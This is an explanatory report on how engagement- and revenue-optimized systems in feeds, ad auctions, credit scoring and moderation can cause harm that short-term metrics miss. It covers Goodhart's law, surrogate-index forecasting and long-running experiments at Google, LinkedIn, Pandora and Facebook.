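# Early signals of harm behind good metrics in recommenders, advertising, credit scoring and content moderation

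## What dashboards show late and what counts as an early warning

Online platforms and lenders use software to decide which video plays next, which advertisement fills a slot, who gets a loan and which post comes down. Firms tune this software to improve numbers such as clicks, revenue or approved loans, which managers follow on dashboards, screens of charts that refresh daily or even hourly. Better numbers usually come with a better product. In harmful optimization, however, a team improves a measured target in a way that damages the people or the long-term result the target is meant to serve.

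Meanwhile, the dashboard looks fine because the number on it really is rising. The harm shows up later in lagging metrics, which move only after it has built up, such as the share of users who stay for a year or a lender's write-offs. Lawsuits are slower still, too slow to help anyone tune a feed. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on both platforms to settle claims by 47 states over teenage social media addiction, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

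A leading indicator is a measure that changes, or an observation that someone records, before the lagging metric moves. It can be a statistic or an engineer's memo. Lead time runs from the first recorded signal to the first movement of the lagging metric, or to the public discovery of the harm.

### What the four systems optimize

A recommender selects and orders the items a user sees. Most recommenders do this by predicting engagement, which means actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. A model estimates how likely each action is, and a formula adds up the estimates, giving more weight to actions the designers consider stronger signs of value (Partnership on AI, *Beyond Engagement*). The commercial case for ranking this way is good. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of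 a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell over three months by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Operators track clicks, watch time and, most importantly, retention, which is whether users keep coming back, measured for example by daily active users. Retention registers harm slowly, because a user who is fed up can take months to leave. It never registers harm to a user who regrets last night's two hours of scrolling but opens the app again in the morning, and who therefore counts as a success on both watch time and retention.

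An ad auction decides which ad fills each slot, and the highest bid does not always win. Instagram tells users that the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", a score that combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, and a rating of the ad's quality. Google's *The ad auction* describes a similar score, called Ad Rank, which also includes the context of the search. Operators watch revenue, clicks and the number of ads shown, and fraudulent ads can do well on all three measures. Someone who clicks on an ad for a shop that does not exist, and pays, has done what the model predicted, and the purchase becomes training data. The quality rating draws partly on feedback from people who hide an ad, but the victim has no reason to hide it until the parcel fails to arrive, and may then complain to a bank or the police instead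 of the platform.

A credit score predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan on time, and is calculated from their credit history. Lenders use it to decide whom to lend to, at what rate and up to what limit, according to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US consumer finance regulator CFPB. The score usually predicts whether the borrower will default within the next 24 months, according to *Credit Scores*, a primer from the think tank American Action Forum. Lenders therefore see applications, approvals and new lending every day, but must wait two years to fully check the prediction.

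Accounting rules also add a delay. Under the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail Credit Classification and Account Management Policy*, US banks must write off a loan with fixed installments once it is 120 days past due, and a revolving account such as a credit card at 180 days. If a borrower owes a first installment on February 1 and never pays anything, the lender can see the missed payment on February 2, but the write-off may come as late as June 1. The missed payment therefore gives about four months' warning. Many defaults take longer to appear because the borrower pays for a while first. Neither missed payments nor write-offs include good applicants wrongly rejected because of their scores. The lender does not find out about these mistakes because, without a loan, there is no repayment record.

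Content moderation systems find posts that break a platform's rules and remove them or show them to fewer people. Platforms can most easily count their own efforts, such as posts removed, user reports handled, and the share of removals made before anyone complained. Facebook (2021) reported that this share had passed 97 percent for hate speech, but conceded that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content, which it estimates by labeling a sample of views.

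Labeling by hand is slow, and firms that relied on it measured prevalence monthly or quarterly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that uses a language model to label content and measures prevalence daily. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a team that watches only reports can miss a rise. Prevalence can miss harm too, since Meta's figure excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, according to Meta's *Prevalence*, and doesn't count posts removed by mistake. Meta separately publishes the precision of its enforcement, meaning the share of actions that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91 percent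 on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

### Short tests and Goodhart's law

Firms change their systems before the slow numbers arrive. They rely on A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed product and compare them with users who have the old one. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Firms review the outcomes they care about most only quarterly or yearly, and the specialists agreed that no experiment of ordinary length could observe those outcomes directly. So a team decides to launch by extrapolating from a week or two of clicks and impressions, perhaps with a quality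 score. That is usually good enough for a single launch, but thousands of launches that all had to pass on clicks put the whole product under steady pressure to produce clicks.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control, and that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized the idea. Clicks are the standard example online. When nobody is chasing clicks, a click is fair evidence that a reader wanted the article. Once a ranking system rewards clicks, publishers write headlines to get them. Partnership on AI describes clickbait as exactly the difference between what users click on and what they value.

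Goodhart's law doesn't specify how soon a target stops being a good measure, or whether it must. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes mathematical work that treats the gap between the measured score and the true goal as an error, and examines what happens as selection for high scores gets stronger. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selection keeps finding things that are really good. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from error, and further selection achieves nothing or, in the worst case, makes results on the true goal worse. In a feed, the error might be the outrage or idle curiosity that draws a click but leaves the reader no better off. A firm can therefore use a metric safely for years and run into trouble later just by optimizing it harder.

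### Three questions to put to each case

Warning signs are easy to find after a failure. To separate a usable warning from hindsight, it helps to ask whether the signal moved before the lagging metric, whether anyone read it as a warning at the time, and whether the firm changed anything.

A signal should be dated from when somebody first had the result. A pattern that an analyst finds in old logs after a scandal may be useful next time, but it was not an early warning. It is harder to establish whether anyone read the signal as a warning, since a number can sit in a database for years without anyone drawing a conclusion from it. The best evidence is a written objection from the time, like those that staff raised over Facebook's 2018 change to its feed ranking and that expert testers raised before the April 2025 update of ChatGPT. The firm's response is weaker evidence of whether the signal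 was sound, because managers can overrule a good warning or act on a poor one and be lucky.

False alarms make a signal less useful, especially when real harm is rare. Suppose a platform tests 10,000 changes in a year, 100 of which would do serious damage, and a signal catches 90 of those 100 but also goes off for one in ten harmless changes. It will raise 1,080 alarms, and 990 of them will be false. A team that stopped a launch at every alarm would be wrong to do so eleven times out of twelve, and after a few months of that, people tend to stop looking at the alarms. Designers of alerts know about this problem. Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest's system pages the person on call only when prevalence has shifted over a week by more than a preset threshold, which the team derives from the smallest change its sample can detect.

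False alarms are seldom recorded. When an analyst delays a launch over a false alarm, nobody sues and hardly anyone writes it up. The false alarm rate is therefore unknown for most of the signals in the documented cases, and it can't be calculated from only the warnings that came true.

### Where the record comes from

Much of the best quantitative evidence comes from the firms' own researchers, who have the data and can run the experiments. They and their employers also choose what to publish, and they mostly publish methods that worked. The Pinterest paper is typical in reporting relative improvements but keeping the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential. Some selection also happens during testing. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large, especially if the change is obviously bad, so long experiments contain few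 of the worst ideas. But their participants suspected that changes that look good at first and prove bad later, or the reverse, are probably overrepresented in print because they make more interesting reading. The published record seems to overrepresent both successes and reversals, though it is hard to say by how much.

Other findings stay inside the firm. Project Mercury was a 2020 study that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen. According to a court filing by US school districts, described by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta ended the work without publishing it. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped because the study's method was flawed, as The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reported. The filing is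 one side's account, and press reports can't settle the dispute over method. A senior Meta data analyst gave a Tennessee jury a more general reason for keeping user research private, saying he had seen in an earlier leak how such work gets "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Other signals were never collected. Court documents made public in October 2026 describe Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

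Leaks fill part of this gap. The largest came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, in 2021. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab has put material from it into a searchable archive, FBarchive. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, the archive holds roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 internal documents dating from 2016 onward, and has been open to the public since October 2023. Because these are chat threads and research notes from the time, they are unusually good evidence of who took what as a warning, although the archive blacks out the names of staff below top management. But a whistleblower has little reason to copy the file on a launch that staff feared and that then went well. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had an obvious interest in complaining to investors that the leak used selected documents to paint a false picture, but he was right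 that someone had selected them.

Lawsuits bring out many more internal documents. Two consolidated cases against the owners of Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had produced millions of pages by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025). The public sees a small part of these, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose what they present in order to win. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) describes the material that surfaced as embarrassing to the companies, as expected from such a selection. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, then opened a website with its own selection of the trial evidence, intended to show that the companies had designed their products to addict children.

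Regulators can make firms report on a schedule, in good periods and bad. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report every six months. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would publish its own integrity reports on the same schedule from 2026. Bank supervisors also set the definitions, so a write-off at one US bank means much the same as a write-off at another. Investigations, by contrast, usually begin when an agency already suspects a problem, so their findings, like court exhibits, over-represent failures.

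What an outside audit can examine depends a lot on who arranged the access. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes a review for which the company gave an advisory group confidential details of how it samples, labels and measures violations. Outsiders almost never see such details, but the group's task was to judge whether the metrics Facebook already published were accurate and meaningful, which left little room to ask what else the company should have been counting. Researchers who work without a firm's permission can choose their own questions. They often set up test accounts to see what a system shows a given kind of user, such as a thirteen-year-old. This lets them document what the feed delivered, but not whether anyone at the company knew about it.

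## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

Teams extrapolate from a two-week test to a year of retention using proxy metrics, which are short-term measures, such as clicks or visits, that may help predict the long-term effect. Medical researchers had the same problem before the web existed. A cancer trial that counts deaths can take many years, so they looked for outcomes they could measure sooner, such as tumor shrinkage.

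Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set two conditions for using a stand-in, or surrogate, in place of the true outcome. The surrogate must help predict that outcome, and once we know how the surrogate has developed in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. Tumor size fails the second condition if one of the drugs has life-threatening side effects, because two patients whose tumors shrank equally then face different risks depending on which drug they took. Other statisticians at the time required only that the surrogate correlate well enough with the true outcome.

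Prentice did not expect a surrogate to work for every treatment. He wrote that blood pressure might be an adequate surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but hardly for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, clicks may be a fair surrogate when a platform tests faster page loading but a poor one when it tests new headlines.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, built on Prentice's condition to make forecasts when no single dataset holds everything. The experiment shows who got the change and how the proxies responded, but it ends too soon to show the outcome. Older records contain both the proxies and the outcome, but nothing about the change. The analyst uses the older records to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from the proxies S and from characteristics X that people had beforehand, such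 as age or past activity. This prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(S, X) = the average Y of people with proxies S and characteristics X in the older records

The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. If a lottery decided who got the change, the rest is a subtraction:

estimated long-term effect = average μ in the treated group − average μ in the control group

With a linear model, the long-term effect of a change is forecast by multiplying its effect on each proxy by that proxy's weight in the older records and adding the results. Suppose that in those records one extra visit a week goes with 2 more points of retention, and one extra saved post goes with half a point. A change that adds 0.1 visits and reduces saved posts by 0.2 is then forecast to raise retention by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 points. Because the weights come from the records, managers don't have to decide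 how many saved posts a visit is worth.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a job training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomized trial had followed people for nine years. The program raised the quarterly employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, but the effect started large and faded. Treating the average effect over the first six quarters as permanent would have given a forecast of 11.7 points. The surrogate index, using the same six quarters and weights from three other California locations, gave 6.1. With only one quarter of data, it gave 1.1. The index can therefore correct for a fading effect, provided that the older records include similar careers and the analyst waits long enough to see some of the pattern.

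### What has to be true

The forecast is right only if nothing hidden drives both the proxies and the outcome. Random assignment makes the comparison inside the experiment fair, but nobody assigned clicks at random in the older records. People with a lot of free time click more and stay longer, so the records make clicks look more valuable than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that forecasts which ignore this kind of confounding come out too high. At a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up, staff from media platforms doubted that anyone could ever fully remove the confounding.

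The change must also affect the long-term outcome only through the proxies. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with advertising. When ads are informative, a click usually indicates interest in the product, so clicks tend to predict purchases. Clickbait ads attract clicks from people who have no such interest. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a proxy should improve the forecast of purchases, because people who feel tricked tend to leave quickly. More proxies generally help, but only if they capture how the change causes harm.

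Finally, the relation in the older records must still hold for the people in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this comparability and note that earlier work on surrogates relied on it without stating it.

An analyst cannot test these assumptions when the two datasets are separate. If part of the effect bypasses the proxies and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with a true effect of any size, in either direction. The index still produces an estimate with a margin of error, often a narrower margin than a direct measurement would have. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this margin covers only sampling error and leaves out any bias from confounding.

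The index is harder to apply to a permanent product change, such as a new ranking formula, than to a training course that ends, because the change keeps affecting users after the experiment. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore forecast each period's proxies from the previous period's, repeating this step into the future. In two experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat, each with over a million users, their method had about 60 percent less bias than two simpler ways of extrapolating. It still depends on each period's proxies capturing the change's effects up to that point.

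### How a forecast can get the sign wrong

In this invented example, an effect bypasses the proxy. In a platform's past data, 1 percent more clicks goes with 0.3 percent more retention. A team tests sensational headlines, and clicks rise by 4 percent. The index forecasts 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 percent more retention, so the team launches the headlines. But the articles disappoint readers, which lowers retention by 2 percent without reducing clicks. The true effect is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 percent. The forecast has the wrong sign even though the rise in clicks and the past relation were both real.

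Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, a name from *Criteria for surrogate end points*. The standard medical example is a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug made them rarer, so regulators approved it. Follow-up trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts.

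*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. Might the treatment directly cause harm that the surrogate doesn't measure? Might a common cause explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another? For instance, a change to a platform might increase clicks among devoted users who would have stayed anyway. Answering these questions takes judgment, but a product team can do it before it has any data.

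*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more useful by comparison. Bing's executives judged long-term progress by its share of all searches and by revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if such short-term gains matched the long-term goals, Bing should deliberately make its results worse.

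To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Total queries are the product of the number of users, sessions per user and queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to judge the results. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a user who stops after one query may have found the answer or given up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Suppose bad results raise queries per session from 2 to 2.4 and lower sessions per user from 10 to 9. Total queries per user still rise, from 20 to 21.6, so the harm is visible only when the two factors are measured separately.

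Bing made sessions per user a key part of the score it used to judge experiments. A Bing experiment published the following year, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, supported this choice by showing that users given deliberately worse results gradually came back less often. The original bug was easy to recognize because the results were obviously bad. A subtler fall in quality would have improved the same metrics without prompting anyone to look for a bug.

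### How often this happens

Most of the workshop participants did not consider sign reversals a common problem. A sign reversal is a change that looks good in the short run but proves bad in the long run, or vice versa. Microsoft once searched its experiments for statistically significant results that later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Participants did know of exceptions, mainly in changes to how a system judges the quality or relevance of content, in games that push players to spend money until they leave, and in some pricing experiments.

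This is more reassuring about the average test than about harmful optimization, because teams that tune a feed for engagement or a game for revenue work in the areas where reversals are most common. Rare reversals also add up. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year, so a reversal rate of one in a thousand would mean more than 25 misleading tests a year. The true rate is unknown because, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge, hardly anyone has published systematic evidence on how effects develop over time.

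Participants also agreed that the best simple forecast is often the short-run value of the target metric itself. To predict how a change will affect daily active users in six months, a team looks at its effect on daily active users this week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. More elaborate indices often predict no better than this. They are more likely to help when the outcome is a rare event such as booking a holiday, when revenue and engagement move in opposite directions, or when the product is new.

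Participants tended to prefer a simple index, even where a complicated one might forecast better. Managers want to know why a number moved, and they lose trust in a score that nobody can explain. A simple index also helps with early warning. If a forecast is favorable only because clicks rose while every other component fell, someone can see that in a sum of four terms but probably not in a model with four hundred.

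The best public test of the simple approach comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 200 past tests of personalization algorithms, covering 1,098 changed versions. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, then checked whether the predicted and actual averages led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither). The conclusions matched about 95 percent of the time.

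That figure makes the method look better than it is, because about 79 percent of the two-month results were not significant either way, and a rule that always predicted "no detectable effect" would have matched all of those. The results for launch decisions are more informative. Using the forecast, a firm would have launched 65 percent of the versions that showed a significant gain at two months, and 79 percent of its launches would have been correct. It would not have launched any version that was significantly harmful at two months. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the time saved probably justifies missing some successful versions. A firm would need about 53 percent more tests to make up for those it missed, and with two-week tests it could in principle run four times as many.

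This is good evidence for a firm choosing between a two-week and a two-month test, but it doesn't show what happens in month six. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used for the forecast, so some of the agreement between the two numbers is built in. A change might raise a metric by 1 percent for two weeks, while it is new, and lower it by 0.2 percent from then on. The 63-day average would still be slightly positive, at about 0.07 percent, even though the effect had been negative for seven weeks. Over a full year, the average would be about −0.15 percent. A firm could approve this change based on either the forecast or the two-month measurement, and the agreement between them would count as a success in the study.

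Evidence over longer periods is thinner. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Sigerson and colleagues found no detectable difference between estimates from a surrogate index with more than one month of data and the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the firm's existing practice. These results are encouraging for the index, but they come from one application, and the researchers note that their comparison between targeting by the index and targeting by the true outcome had little statistical power.

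### Noise that looks like a relationship

A firm can avoid much of the confounding in user records by learning from past experiments instead. An analyst plots each experiment's effect on clicks against its later effect on retention, then estimates how much a given rise in clicks has increased retention. Participants preferred this approach for firms with enough long experiments. Many firms have too few, because the analyst needs at least as many long experiments as there are proxies in the index.

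Correlated measurement error can also make clicks appear to drive retention when none of the tested changes affected either. Suppose a platform tests a change that does nothing, and by chance slightly more heavy users land in the treated group. Heavy users both click more and stay longer, so the test shows small rises in clicks and retention that the change didn't cause. In the next such test, the treated group happens to get fewer heavy users, and both measures fall. After a hundred of these tests, the plotted results form a rising line, and the analyst concludes that clicks drive retention. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple check, in which the analyst randomly reshuffles who counts as treated, so that no true effect can exist, and sees whether the line still appears.

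One remedy is to split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. The random errors in the two halves are independent, so they do not create a false correlation between the two effects. Firms can also run larger experiments, or estimate the noise and correct for it.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, took the last course with 307 tests of a large recommender. They rate a proxy by how closely its measured effect follows the true long-term effect:

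proxy quality = correlation between the true effects ÷ √(1 + noise/signal)

A proxy's quality is its correlation with the long-term outcome divided by the square root of one plus its noise-to-signal ratio. Noise is the variance of the random error in one experiment's measurement of the proxy, and signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. Suppose saved posts have a correlation of 0.9 with long-term retention and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8. Their quality is 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.30. Clicks have a correlation of only 0.6 but a ratio of 1.25, so their quality is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.40, which makes them the better proxy. With 16 times as many users, the noise shrinks 16-fold and saved posts become the better proxy, with a quality of about 0.73 compared with 0.58 for clicks.

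The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. A firm that runs thousands of small tests has a sound statistical reason to rely on measures that move easily, like clicks, even if it knows that a measure that moves less is closer to what it wants. Netflix has tried to ease this trade-off. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives a weighted mix of the proxy and the main business metric that gives the main metric more weight in larger tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes an earlier project at the company, in which staff replayed candidate launch rules on 123 past tests and adopted a new proxy as a result. They had computed it for 257 tests by the time they wrote the paper.

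### Teams that aim at the proxy, and users whom it misleads

Past experiments are a guide only while new changes resemble old ones. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that notices engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. A team with a target to meet then starts sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement jumps because users received a notification that morning, but there is no reason to expect day-60 engagement to rise too. Prentice's warning about blood pressure also applies here, since the notification is a different treatment from the ones that established the link.

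Goodhart's law applies to an index even if nobody cheats, because a firm that launches whatever scores well gradually accumulates changes that raise the index in ways that make it a poor predictor of the long-term outcome. The sensible precaution is to keep running some long experiments and check the index's forecasts against their results. Sigerson and colleagues say there is no other way to validate an index. However, these checks are weaker for forecasts of harm, where they matter most, because teams stop obviously bad tests early and so have fewer long-run results for harmful changes than for beneficial ones.

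A proxy that works on average can also mislead for particular groups. More watch time might be a good sign in a new user but suggest approaching fatigue in someone who already watches for hours. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes counting "fragile" segments, groups of users in which the short-term effect is in the opposite direction to the long-term effect on all users. In simulated tests on public data, 13 percent of segments were fragile in advertising and 68 percent in video recommendation, yet decisions based on the best proxies agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4 percent of the time.

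Both results are weaker than they look. The long-term outcome favored launching in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests, so a rule of launching everything would also have scored 98.4 percent. The fragility count compares each group's clicks or watch time with the long-term result for all users, not with that group's own long-term result. In a fragile segment, the proxy may therefore be correctly showing that a change that is good overall is bad for that group. Fragile segments are still worth checking as a possible warning, but 68 percent is not the share of users for whom the proxy was wrong.

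Short experiments overrepresent very active users and miss anyone who does not open the app during the test. Someone who is using the app less because the feed has become unpleasant is less likely to be counted than someone who checks it ten times a day.

### Outcomes that nobody put into the forecast

All these methods forecast an outcome the firm has chosen, which in the industry examples is a business outcome such as retention, revenue or viewing. Even a perfect forecast of retention would count a user who regrets last night's scrolling as a success, provided they keep coming back. It would also leave out people who are not users, such as someone who loses a job over a false post on a platform they have never joined.

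Mathematically, Y need not be a business outcome. Athey and colleagues could forecast employment because California's unemployment insurance records covered the same people for nine years. To forecast regret or lost sleep in the same way, a platform would first need long-term records of them.

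## What long-running experiments revealed about ads, notifications and content quality

A few platforms have let experiments run for months or years instead of the usual two weeks. Some compare two versions of a single feature. Others withhold one change or many from a holdout group of randomly chosen users while everyone else gets them. Sigerson and colleagues counted at least seven platforms that run single-feature experiments for three months or longer. The published examples mostly concern ads, notifications and low-quality content, where a firm can easily make short-term gains that lead to losses later.

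### Google and ads blindness

Google earns money when people click on the ads next to its search results, so showing more ads usually raises revenue immediately. But users who keep seeing useless ads may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes how the company measured both.

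Running an ordinary A/B test for longer would not have isolated the change in users' habits. The group with more ads clicks more because there is more to click on, and this direct effect varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. These swings can be larger than the change in habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang write in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that they found it basically impossible to correct for the swings with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

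Their first remedy was a post-period. One group of users sees more ads than the other for several months, and then, in the post-period, both groups get the same treatment. If the first group still clicks less, the difference must come from habits it picked up during the test. A pre-period before the test, when both groups also get the same treatment, shows whether they were alike to begin with. But this method gives an answer only after the test is over.

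To measure users' learning while the experiment runs, Hohnhold and colleagues added a group that also sees the extra ads but has new members every day. Google draws these members from a large pool of users who almost always see the normal page. On any given day, both groups see the extra ads, but the fixed group has been seeing them for weeks and the daily group is mostly new to them. The difference between their click rates shows how much the fixed group has learned so far.

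In ten experiments with different ad loads and ranking rules, willingness to click changed quickly at first and then leveled off. One formula fitted all ten reasonably well:

learned change after t weeks = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the level at which the change settles, and k is the speed of learning, which the researchers could treat as the same in every experiment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform increases its ad load and revenue rises by 6 percent immediately. Users' willingness to click then falls toward a level 8 percent below the old one, at a rate of 0.1 a week. Compared with the old level, revenue after t weeks is

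1.06 × (1 − 0.08 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)))

At week 2, when a typical test ends, willingness to click has fallen by only 1.5 percent and revenue is still up by about 4.5 percent. The gain disappears around week 12, and revenue eventually settles about 2.5 percent below where it started. A manager who looks at total revenue since launch can easily overlook the loss, because the early gains outweigh the later losses until about week 33.

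The comparison with the daily group gives a much earlier warning. If previous studies have established the rate of 0.1, the firm knows that a third of the learning is over by week 4. A fall of 2.6 percent measured then implies an eventual fall of about 8 percent, and the firm has roughly eight weeks before revenue drops below its old level. But the forecast triples any measurement error, so an error of half a percentage point at week 4 becomes one and a half points.

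Four weeks is still a long time for a company that tests thousands of changes, so Hohnhold and colleagues looked for quick measurements that would predict the eventual change in clicking. They found that it could be predicted from the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ad was and how good the page behind it was. The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains that raising the ad load lowers average ad quality, because a company has to include worse ads to show more of them.

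Each data point for this model took a study of about three months, so the team had few of them, and several came from similar changes. The team kept its models simple because a complicated model can easily fit chance patterns in so little data. These models worked for changes to which ads appeared and how many, but the team found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

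In response to these results, Google changed its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, because the learned effects were strong there. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for both users and the business, though they were assessing their own company's decision. Few other firms have documented giving up immediate revenue because of measured early signs of harm.

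LinkedIn, the professional network, copied the design and got a milder result. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, split revenue into four factors:

revenue = visits × ads per visit × clicks per ad × price per click

More ads raise the second factor immediately. The other three can fall later if members visit less, ignore the ads, or click so rarely that advertisers leave. For about three months, around a million members had a minimum gap of three posts between ads instead of the usual six. They became less willing to click, as users had at Google, but this learned change was much smaller than the immediate one, and the extra ads still raised revenue.

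Most of the learned effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them. Members who visited every day adjusted quickly and then changed little, while those who had not visited for a month took much longer to adjust, so early results mainly reflect the habits of heavy users.

### Pandora's 21 months of extra ads

Pandora is a US music service whose free version plays ads between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Each of nine groups had a different schedule, with three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile app, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

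In the last month of the experiment, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9 percent fewer hours than users with the normal load, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8 percent more. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent at the start and 0.07 percent by the end. A one-month test would have shown the right direction but understated the effect by a factor of about three, which is enough to distort a decision that weighs lost listeners against extra ad revenue.

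About 40 percent of the eventual decline in listening came from people who did not listen at all that month, 42 percent from people who listened on fewer days, and only 18 percent from shorter listening on active days. A team that tracked only listening time per active day would have missed most of the harm.

It is less clear that the extra ads were a mistake. The top group heard 38 percent more ads per hour than normal, so even though it listened for fewer hours, it heard roughly a third more ads in total. The increase may well have been profitable if advertisers bought the extra slots at close to the usual price. More ads also led more listeners to buy the ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. The researchers had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the results meant for company policy, so we can't tell from their paper whether Pandora changed its ad load in response.

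In Pandora's ordinary records, ad loads varied with listeners' age and city because advertisers' demand did, and listening habits also differ by age and city. When Goli and colleagues applied standard statistical methods to this natural variation, the results suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions, whereas in the experiment more ads increased them.

A second Pandora experiment changed the ad load for more than seven million users over 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect on listening took over a year to settle, as in the first experiment, but the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. A rise in ad-free subscriptions may therefore be a quicker sign that ads are bothering people, though it looks like good news on a revenue dashboard.

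### Fewer notifications

A notification can bring someone back to an app within minutes, so sending fewer tends to look bad in a short test. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes Facebook's data scientists on an experiment that limited some users to a few highly relevant notifications. Usage fell at first, but the data scientists suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the experiment going for a year. They reported that usage slowly recovered and ended up higher than among other users.

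If the team had stopped the experiment after two weeks, Facebook would have rejected an improvement and kept sending notifications that annoyed people. Nothing in the early usage data suggested that the experiment should run longer. The team continued because of a hunch and a survey in which users rated how good their notifications were.

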